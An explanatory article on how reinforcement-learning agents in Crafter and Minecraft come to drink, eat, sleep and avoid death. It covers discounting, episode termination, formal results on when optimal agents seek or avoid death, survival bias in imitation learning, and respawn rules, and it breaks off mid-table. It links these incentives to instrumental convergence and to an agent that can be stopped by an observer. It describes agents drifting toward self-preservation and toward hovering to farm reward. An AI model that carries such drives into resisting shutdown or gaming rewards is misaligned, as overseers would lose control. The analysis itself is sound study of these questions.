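# Self-preservation in survival games: how trained agents come to eat, drink, sleep and avoid death

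## The games, their survival rules and how agents are trained

Crafter and Minecraft are open-world survival games in which the player gathers materials and builds tools while trying to stay alive. Researchers use both to train artificial agents that learn by trial and error. In Crafter, an agent earns most of its reward for doing things for the first time in a run, such as making a pickaxe, collecting coal or drinking water. Later drinks don't earn this reward, but an agent must keep drinking to survive more than a few hundred steps, and it can't make anything once it is dead. Writers on AI safety argue that agents with very different final goals will share certain means, including staying in operation. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, and repeated drinking in Crafter looks like a small example of it. The drinking may also be only what the game's author designed the game to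 produce. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the agents learn and exactly what kills them.

### How agents learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, picks an action and gets back a number, the *reward*, which the environment's designers have chosen as a measure of success. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. For agents trained on these games, the policy is usually a neural network, and at the start of training it picks actions more or less at random.

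An *episode* is one run of the game, which ends when the player dies or a time limit is reached. The next episode starts in a new world. The player loses everything it carried, but the policy persists and keeps learning, often over thousands of episodes. Death in a game therefore differs from shutdown, in which the people responsible for an AI system switch it off.

Training does not push the policy towards the next reward alone. It pushes towards the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come in the episode, with later ones counting for less:

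R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number just below 1. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets it at 0.997 for DreamerV3, an algorithm that has played both Crafter and Minecraft. At that setting, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.74 now if it is 100 steps ahead, and about 0.05 if it is 1,000 steps ahead.

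The return isn't known until the rewards have come in, so many algorithms train a second network, called the *value function* or critic, to estimate it. Given a state of the game, the critic predicts the discounted reward still to come. If the return after an action is higher than the critic predicted, training makes the policy more likely to choose that action in similar situations, and if the return is lower, less likely. The procedure includes no explicit instruction to stay alive.

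The end of an episode enters through the critic. In simplified form, the number that the critic learns to predict for a given step is

r + γ · c · v(next state),

where v(next state) is the critic's own estimate for the state that follows, and c is a flag that equals 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it has ended for good. With c at 0 the whole second term vanishes, and only the reward of that last step remains. *Termination* means an ending of this kind, after which the learning algorithm counts all later reward as zero. A *time limit* also stops the episode, after a fixed number of steps and whatever the agent has done, but an algorithm can treat it as a mere interruption and leave c at 1.

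Algorithms differ in where they get their experience. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game from past play, then trains its policy and critic on imagined sequences 16 steps long. The model also learns to predict the flag c, so it can predict that an imagined step into lava will end the episode. The critic estimates the rewards that would follow the sixteenth step. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older and very widely used method, learns from actual play without building a model of the game.

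### The rules of Crafter

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter as a simpler and much faster relative of Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new random world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees a small colour picture of the player's surroundings, which extends four cells to either side and three above and below. Under this map, the picture shows the player's levels and belongings as icons and digits, so the agent has to learn to read its thirst, like everything else, from the screen. Its 17 actions cover moving, sleeping, interacting with what is in front of the player, placing things, making tools and doing nothing.

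The player has four levels: health, food, water and rest. Each starts at its maximum of nine. The source code, which Hafner (2021) released with the game, fixes how fast they change:

| Level | Player awake | Player asleep | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | falls by 1 every 26 steps | falls by 1 every 51 steps | a cow (6 points) or a ripe plant (4 points) |
| Water | falls by 1 every 21 steps | falls by 1 every 41 steps | drinking from a lake (1 point a time) |
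| Rest | falls by 1 every 31 steps | rises by 1 about every 11 steps | sleeping |
| Health, if food, water and rest are all above zero | rises by 1 every 26 steps | rises by 1 every 13 steps | time |
| Health, if any of them is at zero | falls by 1 every 16 steps | falls by 1 every 31 steps | refilling the empty level |

A level does no harm until it is empty, so a player with one point of water heals as fast as a player with nine. Health falls no faster when three levels are empty than when one is, and an empty rest level stops doing harm as soon as the player falls asleep. A careless player can therefore go a long time without visible harm before health starts to decline slowly.

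We can calculate from the table how long a player survives without water or food. A player that never drinks, and meets no other danger, runs out of water at step 189 and dies at about step 340. One that drinks and sleeps but never eats lasts until about step 400. To reach the time limit of 10,000 steps, a player would have to drink several hundred times.

Food takes more work to get than water. Cows wander the grassland, and an unarmed agent has to hit one three times before eating it. An agent can also farm. Searching the grass yields a sapling about one time in ten. A planted sapling takes more than 300 steps to ripen, so the agent has to plant it long before getting hungry. Any cow, zombie or skeleton that stands next to the sapling damages it while it grows.

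Sleep is the most dangerous of the three needs. Once the player falls asleep, the game overrides every other action until the rest level is full or something hurts the player. The picture also goes dark while the player sleeps. Zombies live on the grassland and chase a player who comes within eight cells. A zombie's blow takes two health points from a player who is awake and seven from one who is asleep. A player who falls asleep in the open at full health therefore survives the first blow with two points left, wakes up, and has about six steps to get away or win the fight before the next blow kills it.

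The day-night cycle makes this worse. A day in Crafter lasts 300 steps and is darkest around step 210. At night more zombies appear on open grass, and the agent's view becomes narrow and noisy. A full rest level lasts 279 waking steps, so a player gets tired roughly once a day. Hafner notes that surviving the night is difficult without a shelter such as a cave. The player can also make its own shelter by digging into rock and placing stones as walls.

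Skeletons live in caves and shoot arrows, each of which takes two health points. Mountains can also contain lava, and a player who steps into it dies at once, whatever its health. Swords make creatures easier to kill. A zombie has five health points, so killing one takes five blows with bare hands but only one with an iron sword. The only protection against lava is to walk around it or cover it with stone.

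An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. The code sends the learning algorithm the same "done" signal in both cases, but it also reports a number called "discount", which drops to 0 only if the player has died. An algorithm can use this number to treat death as termination and the time limit as an interruption, a distinction it can't make from "done" alone.

### What Crafter rewards

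The reward has two parts. The larger is the *achievement reward*: +1 the first time in an episode that the agent does any of 22 listed things. The list runs as follows:

- collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling and a drink of water
- making a pickaxe and a sword in each of wood, stone and iron
- placing a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant
- defeating a zombie and a skeleton
- eating a cow and eating a ripe plant
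- waking up, which counts only if the rest level has filled, so a player whom a blow wakes early gets nothing

Many of these achievements depend on others. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a nearby table and furnace as well as wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. The agent has to repeat the early steps to reach the later ones, and it has to stay alive throughout. The game is hard for people too. Hafner recorded 100 episodes by five practised human players, who unlocked the whole list in only five episodes.

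The smaller part is the *health reward*. The agent receives +0.1 for each health point it regains and −0.1 for each one it loses. Because health cannot exceed nine, this part cannot change an episode's total by more than 0.9, which is less than the reward for one achievement. Hafner added no separate penalty for dying because the health reward already penalises the agent for the health it loses beforehand. Four of the achievements (drinking, eating each of two foods, and waking up) are also acts of self-maintenance, meaning behaviour that keeps the player's levels up or avoids harm. The agent is rewarded for each of them only once per episode.

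### Craftax-Classic

Crafter is slow by current research standards because it runs as ordinary Python code on a conventional processor. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on graphics processors. Their version, Craftax-Classic, is about 250 times faster. A PPO agent can play a billion steps of it in 51 minutes on a single graphics card. Hafner's original test protocol allowed only a million steps, too few for some behaviour that appears within a billion.

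Craftax-Classic keeps Crafter's 22 achievements and its health reward of 0.1 per point, and it copies the rest of the game as closely as JAX permits. Because JAX requires array sizes to be fixed in advance, Craftax-Classic allows at most three zombies, three cows, two skeletons, three arrows and ten growing plants at a time. Matthews and colleagues report that Crafter seldom has more creatures than this at once. Craftax-Classic also generates terrain with a slightly different kind of random noise. These differences don't change what a player needs to survive, so the two games are nearly interchangeable for studying survival.

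Two agents playing under the same survival rules can weigh a distant death quite differently, depending on the settings of their learning algorithms. In some of their experiments, Matthews and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.37 of its full value, half as much as in DreamerV3.

The same researchers built a larger game, Craftax, with nine floors of dungeons, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. Researchers still use it. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) set agents 256 goals in the game, each written as text. Craftax's rules differ enough from Crafter's that results from one do not automatically carry over to the other.

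### Minecraft

Minecraft, the commercial game that inspired Crafter, is three-dimensional and practically endless. Researchers usually use it through MineRL, a set of competition environments built around the game. Hafner and colleagues based their Minecraft experiments on MineRL. In these experiments, DreamerV3 had to work through a sequence of 12 items ending with a diamond. An episode lasted until the player died or 36,000 steps had passed, which is 30 minutes at 20 steps a second. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. The experimenters chose to end the episode at death, whereas in the ordinary game a dead player can respawn and play on.

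Crafter borrows much from Minecraft, but Minecraft has no thirst or rest levels. Players never need to drink. Sleeping in a bed lets them skip the night, when monsters are about, but they lose no health by staying awake. Later versions of the game send flying monsters after players who haven't slept for three in-game days, but that is an hour of play, twice as long as one of these episodes.

Hunger, the remaining need, is milder than most people would guess. The player has 20 health points, shown as ten hearts, and a hunger bar that also holds 20 points. Exertion drains the bar, so it doesn't fall at a fixed rate as Crafter's does. At 18 hunger points or more, the player slowly heals. At 17 or below, natural healing stops, and at 6 or below, the player can no longer sprint. When the bar is empty, the player loses one health point every four seconds (80 steps).

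Starvation can kill the player only on Hard difficulty. On Easy it stops draining health at five hearts, and on Normal at half a heart, according to a guide by the gaming outlet TheGamer. On Peaceful the player does not need to eat, and hostile creatures do not spawn naturally.

So unless an experimenter has chosen Hard, hunger alone cannot end a Minecraft episode. Food still matters on the other settings, because a starving player on Normal can drop to half a heart, where the next arrow or a short fall kills it, and a player who is merely hungry does not recover from its wounds until it eats. Eating in Minecraft mostly helps a player survive other dangers, such as monsters, falls, lava and drowning. In Crafter, an agent must eat to live past the first few hundred steps. The pressure to eat may therefore differ greatly between the two games, and evidence from one should be checked before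 it is used to explain eating in the other.

### Why Crafter makes survival hard

Crafter has thirst and tiredness, which Minecraft lacks. Hafner's reason for including them is that in earlier test environments "the player can often survive by doing nothing." This is a particular problem for research on agents that get no reward from the game and instead learn from an *intrinsic objective*, such as seeking out things they have not seen before. Crafter has a second version for such agents, with the same world and dangers but a reward that is always zero.

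When doing nothing is safe, an intrinsic objective can have what Hafner calls a degenerate solution, meaning uninteresting behaviour that still satisfies the objective. Suppose an agent's objective is to make its surroundings predictable. In a harmless world, it can get a perfect score by standing in an empty field until time runs out. An agent that did this in Crafter would die by about step 340, and probably sooner because zombies would find it.

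Hafner compares the player's situation to that of animals, which have to adapt to survive and to maintain homeostasis and allostasis. Homeostasis is keeping internal conditions within a livable range, and allostasis is adjusting ahead of need, like drinking before a long walk. On a poster for the same work, Hafner says that having to find water, food and sleep and fight off monsters helps prevent trivial solutions by agents that learn without reward.

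Hafner solved a problem of test design by making Crafter a world in which an agent that fails to look after itself soon cannot do anything else, whatever its objective. Hafner does not present Crafter as an experiment on self-preservation.

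## Why ending the episode makes death costly

Apart from the health reward lost beforehand, an agent that dies in Crafter loses only the reward it would have collected had it lived. Whether this is a loss at all, and how large, depends on the rewards the designers chose and on how the learning algorithm treats the time after death.

### Death as a permanent state with zero reward

Ending the episode at death has the same effect on learning as letting the game continue forever with no reward. For each step, the critic learns to predict r + γ · c · v(next state), and death sets the flag c to 0, so the target for the fatal step is r. Suppose the game instead moved dead players to a room they could never leave, where every step gave a reward of 0. The value of being in that room would be 0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + …, which is 0, so the target for the fatal step would be r + γ·0, which is also r.

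So by dying, the player loses γ · v(next state), where the next state is the one it would have reached by staying alive. This loss is roughly the discounted value of the rest of the episode, so it could be about 3 at one moment and 0.2 at another. DreamerV3 uses a longer formula that blends the critic's estimate with rewards from later imagined steps. The flag multiplies both parts, so the calculation excludes any reward after the death.

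How much an agent loses by dying also depends on its skill, because an agent that would have collected little reward has little to lose. Hafner and colleagues start training with the outputs of the critic and the reward predictor set to zero, because large random predictions can delay learning. At first, then, the critic's estimate for every state is 0, the same as the value of death. The agent has no incentive to stay alive until it begins to find reward, and the incentive grows as its skill improves.

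*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) uses the same construction for agents that a person can stop, such as a self-driving car whose passenger interrupts it out of discomfort. In its model, an outside observer keeps a running total of costs that the agent can't see, and becomes more likely to end the episode as the total rises. Once stopped, the agent stays in a "sink state" with a reward of 0 for every remaining step. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being stopped is never better than continuing, and the agent has a reason to work out what bothers the observer.

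### When an optimal agent avoids death and when it seeks it

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved the equivalence for a very general class of agents. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that no computer could run. AIXI predicts its next observation with a mixture of all the environments a computer could simulate. The probabilities it assigns can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

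They define death in two ways. In the definition they call *semimeasure-death*, the agent dies when it acts and the environment sends nothing back. The agent's policy maps histories to actions, and a history has to end with something the agent has just perceived, so without a new percept it can never act again. If h is the history so far and a is the action, the probability of dying at that step is

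L = 1 − Σ μ(e | h, a),

where μ is the environment and the sum runs over every percept e (an observation together with a reward) that it might send. Their other definition is the *death-state*, a trap in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Here somebody has to choose the reward that comes with this percept, and the choice affects behaviour.

The equivalence theorem shows that any environment with semimeasure-death can be matched with one that has an explicit death-percept, so that every policy has the same value in both environments. The second environment assigns the missing probability to the death-percept, which gives reward 0 and repeats forever once it appears. The proof separates the possible futures in which the agent is still alive from those in which it has died. Futures after death contribute a reward of 0, and the others are identical in the two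 environments. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. A Crafter agent can likewise learn to avoid dying without an internal representation of death.

Two further theorems concern an optimal agent that knows its environment. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has nothing to decide.

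- If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. That action is worth 0, and some other action must be worth more than 0.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent will take such an action whenever it has one. Every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, and death is worth exactly 0.

Death is the worst thing that can happen to the agent if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues write that, in a certain sense, the range of rewards "parameterises a universal agent's self-preservation drive".

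The theorems deal only with certain death. An agent with positive rewards can still accept a risk of dying if the expected reward is high enough. Suppose a safe action is worth 0.6, while a dangerous one kills the agent one time in five and is otherwise worth 1. The dangerous action is worth 0.8 on average, so an optimal agent takes it. Neither theorem applies directly to Crafter, because it mixes positive and negative rewards. Whether survival is better than death there depends on whether continuing from the current state is worth more than 0. Martin and colleagues also warn that agents people can actually build may behave differently from their ideal ones.

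AIXI also differs from a game agent in having only one life. Martin and colleagues show that each time it survives a real risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it can't learn from dying. A policy trained on Crafter can learn from each of its deaths, so it can find out what kills it much more easily than AIXI can.

The paper ends by tentatively proposing that designers give agents negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent would then have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, and might do so before it became dangerous. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk, and that a safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design.

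### A worked example

The effect doesn't need an ideal agent. Take a discount factor of 0.99 and suppose that an agent, as long as it lives, earns +1 every 100 steps, with the first reward 100 steps away. The value of continuing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99²⁰⁰ + 0.99³⁰⁰ + … ≈ 0.37 + 0.13 + 0.05 + … ≈ 0.58.

Death is worth 0, so the agent should stay alive if continuing is worth more than 0. Suppose its only reward is a penalty of 0.01 on every step, the kind designers often use to make an agent hurry. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing is worth −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent does better by dying at once. If the designers then add 0.02 to the reward of every step, each step gives +0.01, continuing is worth +1, and the agent should stay alive.

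| Reward while alive | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| +1 every 100 steps | 0.58 | live |
| −0.01 every step | −1 | die |
| +1 every 100 steps and −0.01 every step | −0.42 | die |
| −0.01 + 0.02 every step | +1 | live |

The third row shows the case most likely to surprise a designer. The agent has a useful job and collects all the reward for doing it, but the step penalty subtracts more than that reward adds.

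In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.02 per step adds 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 to the value of every policy. When death ends the episode, the constant rewards survival, because the agent receives it only while alive. A policy that lives n more steps gains 0.02 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99), which is 0 for one that dies immediately, 1.27 for one that lasts 100 steps and 2 for one that lives forever.

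The designers could avoid this by also giving the 0.02 reward in the death-state, but an algorithm that stops counting rewards at death never counts it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no decisions, because the zero reward after death stays zero. Subtracting the same number from all the *returns* an algorithm compares in a given state doesn't matter either, and Hafner and colleagues point out that such an offset leaves DreamerV3's policy updates unchanged. Of these changes, only adding a constant to the reward at each step causes the problem, because an agent can change the number of steps.

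### Why distant starvation has a weak pull

The later an agent dies, the less its death reduces its discounted return. If the agent earns reward at a steady rate, dying n steps from now removes a fraction γⁿ of the value of continuing.

| Steps until death | Share of value lost, γ = 0.99 | Share of value lost, γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% |
| 200 | 13% | 55% |
| 340 | 3% | 36% |

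The last row roughly describes a Crafter player at the start of an episode if it never drinks. Certain death from thirst reduces the discounted reward the agent can expect by about 3% with the discount factor that Matthews and colleagues used in some of their Craftax experiments, and by more than a third with DreamerV3's.

Discounting can be read as a constant risk of termination. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that their model reduces to ordinary discounting when the observer has no complaints and each step carries the same background chance of being stopped. An agent with γ = 0.99 behaves like one that values all future reward equally but has a 1% chance of being terminated at every step. It would expect to last about 100 steps, so it would gain little from planning to avoid dying of thirst 340 steps later.

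A trip to the lake also delays reward. Suppose the agent earns nothing during the 20 steps it takes, but the trip removes the danger for good. At γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the value of continuing by 18%, while a death 200 steps away reduces it by only 13%. If the agent had to choose now between drinking and never drinking, it should keep working. At γ = 0.997, the trip reduces the value by 6% and the death by 55%, so the agent should go.

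An agent in Crafter can delay drinking because a low water level does no harm until it reaches zero, so even an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 does best to put off the trip to the lake until death is closer. Heavy discounting should therefore delay self-maintenance more often than it eliminates it. The delay is still dangerous, because an agent that leaves at the last moment has no time to deal with a zombie on the way.

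An agent also has to learn that thirst is dangerous, which is harder when death comes long after the water level starts to fall. DreamerV3 imagines sequences of only 16 steps, so if death is 200 steps away, only the critic's estimates of future reward can account for it. The critic first learns that states just before death have little value, then lowers its estimates for the states that lead to them, and so on back to the point where water begins to run low.

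### The same effect as a bug in imitation learning

Counting reward after death as zero is a known source of bugs when training agents to imitate experts. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output D, the estimated probability that a given action came from the expert, determines the agent's reward. Two reward formulas are common. Both rise as the agent's behaviour becomes more like the expert's, but −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative.

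Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) show in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that positive and negative rewards have opposite effects on how long an agent stays in an episode. With positive rewards, the agent may put off finishing its task because finishing ends the episode and stops the rewards. This is *survival bias*. With negative rewards, it may end the episode by the quickest route, which is *termination bias*. Jena and colleagues trace both biases to the implicit reward of zero after the episode ends.

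Their analysis of survival bias uses an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. The agent copies the expert until one step before the goal. It can then finish and receive a final R, or hover near the goal, alternating a non-expert action with an expert one. The discounted return from hovering is γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + …, which equals γR / (1 − γ²). This is at least R when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for γ above about 0.618. Discount factors used in practice are much higher. At γ = 0.99, the return from hovering is about 50 times the return from finishing.

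Jena and colleagues then trained agents to copy an expert's play in small grid worlds. Agents with positive rewards tended to survive without completing the task. In the simpler worlds, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, agents with negative rewards learned to reach it even when the experimenters fixed D at 0.5, which gives no information about the expert. Each step then gave a reward of log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the agent could stop these losses only by reaching the goal.

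Negative rewards did worse in worlds where the episode could also end without the agent reaching the goal, and agents trained with them settled on poor policies there. In one such world, the agent had to cross a room with lava near the walls, and touching either the lava or the goal ended the episode. Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can take either sign, log D − log(1 − D), so that hovering near the goal earns penalties that cancel the gains. These experiments used only three random seeds per setting, but the direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic of the rewards.

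The bias can differ between two implementations of the same algorithm. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) write that many implementations of imitation learning wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. *DERAIL*, their set of simple diagnostic tasks, includes two designed to detect this error. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one task, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave.

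Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random behaviour when leaving was right. The third did the reverse. An imitation learner with survival bias will therefore look skilled in any task where long life counts as success, such as a survival game. Its long survival would be poor evidence that it had learned anything from the expert about staying alive.

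Valuing death at zero is reasonable in Crafter because the agent gets a reward of 0 when its health doesn't change and it achieves nothing new, and a dead player achieves nothing new in that episode. In GAIL, the zero point is an accident of the reward formula, which unintentionally makes finishing the task worth less than hovering beside it. Adding a bonus or penalty to every step would create the same problem in Crafter.

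### Why a time limit is different

When an episode reaches its time limit, the player is still alive and could have earned more reward. Experimenters usually set the limit so that the agent gets a fresh world to learn from. If the algorithm sets the flag c to 0 at that point, the critic wrongly learns to predict that a healthy, well-supplied player will earn nothing more.

Treating a time limit as a death lowers the critic's estimates for states that were in fact good. It doesn't teach the agent to avoid anything, because the agent can't prevent the time limit. Crafter's image shows no clock, and neither do the observations that Hafner and colleagues list for Minecraft. The critic therefore has no input indicating that the limit is near, and its estimates spread the loss over all the states in which an episode might stop. If every episode runs to a limit of T steps, this is close to adding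 a 1/T chance of death at each step. For Crafter's limit of 10,000 steps, the effect is negligible. A limit of 100 steps would in effect reduce a discount factor of 0.997 to about 0.987, and distant dangers would influence the agent's behavior much less.

The remedy is to leave c at 1 when time runs out, as Crafter's "discount" number allows, and let the critic estimate the reward that would have followed. Setting c to 0 can make sense when the time limit is part of the task, as in a contest that scores whatever a player has after 15 minutes, because any later reward is worth nothing. But this is useful only if the agent can observe how much time is left, and such an agent would have good reason to stop eating and drinking near the end.

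### Ending the episode or respawning in Minecraft

Crafter always ends the episode at death, but Minecraft experimenters have to choose a rule, and their choices have differed. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which agents had to obtain a diamond. An episode ended when the agent got the diamond, died, or reached 18,000 steps. DreamerV3's episodes also end at death, with a limit of 36,000 steps.

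VPT is an agent that learned first from recorded human play and then by reinforcement learning. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that VPT and Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, both use hour-long episodes in which a dead player respawns. This rule is closer to the ordinary game. They adopted the same protocol to test their own agent, Mirror, which follows short video plans that another model generates.

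| Agents | Longest episode | What happens at death |
|---|---|---|
| MineRL Diamond 2021 entries | 15 minutes | the episode ends |
| DreamerV3 | 30 minutes | the episode ends |
| VPT and Dreamer 4 | 60 minutes | the player respawns |
| Mirror, in its main test | 60 minutes | the player respawns |

When death ends the episode, the agent's loss depends on the rewards set for the items it has yet to obtain. In the 2021 contest, rewards rose steeply, from 1 point for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. An agent that died just after making an iron pickaxe had earned at most 547 points and lost its chance at 1,024 more. Hafner and colleagues give one point for each of the 12 items, so death at the same stage forfeits one point out of 12. These losses are upper bounds, because the agent might not have found a diamond even if it had survived. Even the winner of the contest's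 less restricted track found diamonds in only 21 of 100 episodes.

Under respawn the flag c stays at 1, and a player that dies loses the difference between the value of its present position and the value of starting again. It loses its position and the time it takes to get back, and it drops everything it was carrying. It can return for these items, but lava destroys any that fall into it, and the rest disappear after five minutes. A player deep in a mine with an iron pickaxe may have to repeat most of the episode's work. A starving player with no items may even gain by dying, since it comes back with full health and a full hunger bar.

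In the earlier example, where γ = 0.99 and the agent receives +1 every 100 steps, it loses 0.58 in discounted return if death ends the episode. If it respawns and its rewards are delayed by 100 steps, it loses 0.37. With a delay of 500 steps, it loses 0.57, almost as much as if the episode had ended. Respawning makes a greater difference when rewards are negative. An agent with a penalty of 0.01 per step keeps receiving it after respawning, so it can no longer escape the penalty by dying. Likewise, adding a constant to every reward no longer rewards the agent for staying alive.

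A respawn rule affects learning only if the agent learns under it. For its published Minecraft results, Dreamer 4 trained on recorded human play without interacting with the game, so the rule mainly affects its test score.

Ryu and colleagues provide a rare count of deaths. They cut off each of Mirror's 128 test episodes at its first death or at 30 minutes, whichever came first, to match DreamerV3's protocol. Death ended 48 of the episodes, or 38%. The share of episodes with a stone pickaxe fell from 72.7% to 53.1%, and the share with an iron pickaxe fell from 15.6% to 8.6%. Part of the drop must come from halving the time available, and the published figures don't separate this from the effect of the deaths.

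Mirror learned without any reward, so dying in training never deprived it of future reward. It is cautious because, when the player gets hurt, the system temporarily follows its current goal less closely and its video plans shift towards what human players usually do in that position, such as fighting or fleeing. The 38% is therefore a rough measure of how dangerous half an hour of Minecraft is for an agent that imitates human players. Ryu and colleagues did not train a second Mirror under the stricter rule, and cutting finished episodes short can't show whether an agent trained under that rule would have died less often.

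Respawn also lets an agent learn from a death within the same episode. Ryu and colleagues separately tested Mirror in a lava lake, returning it to its starting point each time it fell in. It escaped in only 3% of attempts when they erased its record of past frames after every death. When they let it keep the record across lives, it began to favour particular directions and escaped more often. VPT's imitation-trained policy got no comparable benefit from keeping its record.

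## Which survival behaviour is paid for directly and which is only useful

An agent in Crafter has three reasons to drink. The game gives a reward of +1 for the first drink of an episode, and it also rewards health, which later drinks protect. Drinking has *instrumental value* as well, which is value that comes only from the other rewards a player can earn by staying alive. A trained agent normally learns from all three at once, so watching it drink doesn't show which of them produced the behaviour.

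### What the rewards cover

There are five self-maintenance achievements if killing a zombie counts as self-defence. The agent receives each reward at the same step as the rewarded act, so the learning algorithm can easily connect the reward to the act.

The health reward is less direct. It depends only on health, so a player whose water level rises from one to two gets no health reward at that moment. The benefit comes later, when the player keeps health points it would otherwise have lost. Some useful behaviour earns no achievement and is reinforced only by the health reward and by helping the player earn other rewards later.

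| Behaviour | Achievement reward | Health reward at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking | +1 for the first drink | −0.1 every 16 waking steps once water is at zero |
| Eating | +1 for the first cow, +1 for the first ripe plant | the same, once food is at zero |
| Sleeping | +1 for the first time the player wakes up rested | the same, once rest is at zero |
| Killing a zombie | +1 for the first one | −0.2 for each blow, or −0.7 if the player is asleep |
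| Fleeing or hiding from zombies | none | the same as for killing them |
| Walking around lava | none | −0.9 at once for a player at full health |

Before discounting, the total health reward is the same whether a player dies early or late. A player that steps into lava at full health loses 0.9 in one step, and one that starves loses 0.1 nine times.

The rewards are easier to tell apart in DreamerV3's version of Minecraft. None of the 12 items that Hafner and colleagues reward is food, so the agent never gets a reward for eating itself. It does gain 0.01 for each heart restored and lose 0.01 for each heart lost. Restoring a full bar of ten hearts would earn 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a single item. Hafner and colleagues write of this health reward that they "did not investigate whether this is helpful". If a DreamerV3 agent learned to eat when hungry, it would have to do so for this small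 reward or for the items it could still obtain. The success rates they publish are for obtaining items and don't measure eating.

### One drink in three situations

A drink adds one point of water, which lasts a waking player 21 steps. Suppose that a player at full health never drinks again afterwards, meets no other danger, and earns an average of 0.01 per step from achievements that have nothing to do with survival. The drink then postpones everything that thirst would do to the player by 21 steps, including its death. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the drink is worth roughly this much:

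| Drink | Achievement reward | Health reward | Other reward from living longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the episode, water at 8 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Tenth of the episode, water at 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| A later drink, water already full | 0 | 0 to 0.03 | 0 to 0.08 |

For the first drink, the achievement reward is about nine times as large as all other rewards combined. The agent would get the achievement reward even if its water level were full, so a first drink is poor evidence that it has learned anything about thirst.

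The tenth drink earns no achievement reward, but it delays the player's death from about 165 steps later to about 186. The player earns 0.21 in reward over those 21 extra steps, which discounting reduces to 0.12. The health reward contributes less, because the player still loses the same nine points, only later.

Drinking at full water can still help the player. The level can't rise above nine, but in Hafner's source code a drink also resets the counter that decides when the next point of water disappears. If the level was just about to fall, the drink postpones the fall by 20 steps, which is almost as good as an ordinary drink. It gains nothing if the player has only just drunk. An agent that keeps drinking at full water may be wasting its time or taking advantage of the reset.

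The discount factor can change which reward matters more. At 0.99, the other reward gained from the tenth drink shrinks to 0.04, because it is more than 160 steps away. The health reward rises to 0.07, because health starts to fall long before the player dies. An agent trained at 0.99 might then drink mainly to protect its health reward, while one trained at 0.997 drinks mainly to keep collecting other rewards, though their behaviour could look the same.

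These numbers are too high for a player who will soon be back at the lake anyway, because the drink only postpones the next trip. They are far too low for a player in an emergency. With no water and one health point left, the player has at most 16 steps to drink. If it drinks and then looks after itself, it preserves about 3.2 in other reward and 0.7 in health reward at a discount factor of 0.997. At 0.99, these amounts fall to about 0.9 and 0.4. Instrumental value is the largest part of the drink's value near death at either discount factor.

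### Agents that learn without the game's reward

Hafner trained two agents on the version of Crafter whose reward is always zero, which removes the direct rewards for survival along with all the others. Instead, the agents received a reward for finding new things. One used random network distillation (RND), a method from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). In RND, a network with fixed random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network's errors are large for unfamiliar pictures, and the agent receives the error as its reward. The other agent, Plan2Explore, learns a model of the game and looks for imagined situations from which that model would learn the most.

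Hafner compared them with random play and with three agents that did receive the game's reward, namely PPO, Rainbow (which learns a value for each possible action) and DreamerV2 (the predecessor of DreamerV3). He trained each learning agent ten times, for a million steps each time. The table shows the share of training episodes in which each agent did each thing at least once.

| Agent | Game reward | Drank | Ate a cow | Killed a zombie | Woke up rested |
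|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | no | 9.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 93.6% |
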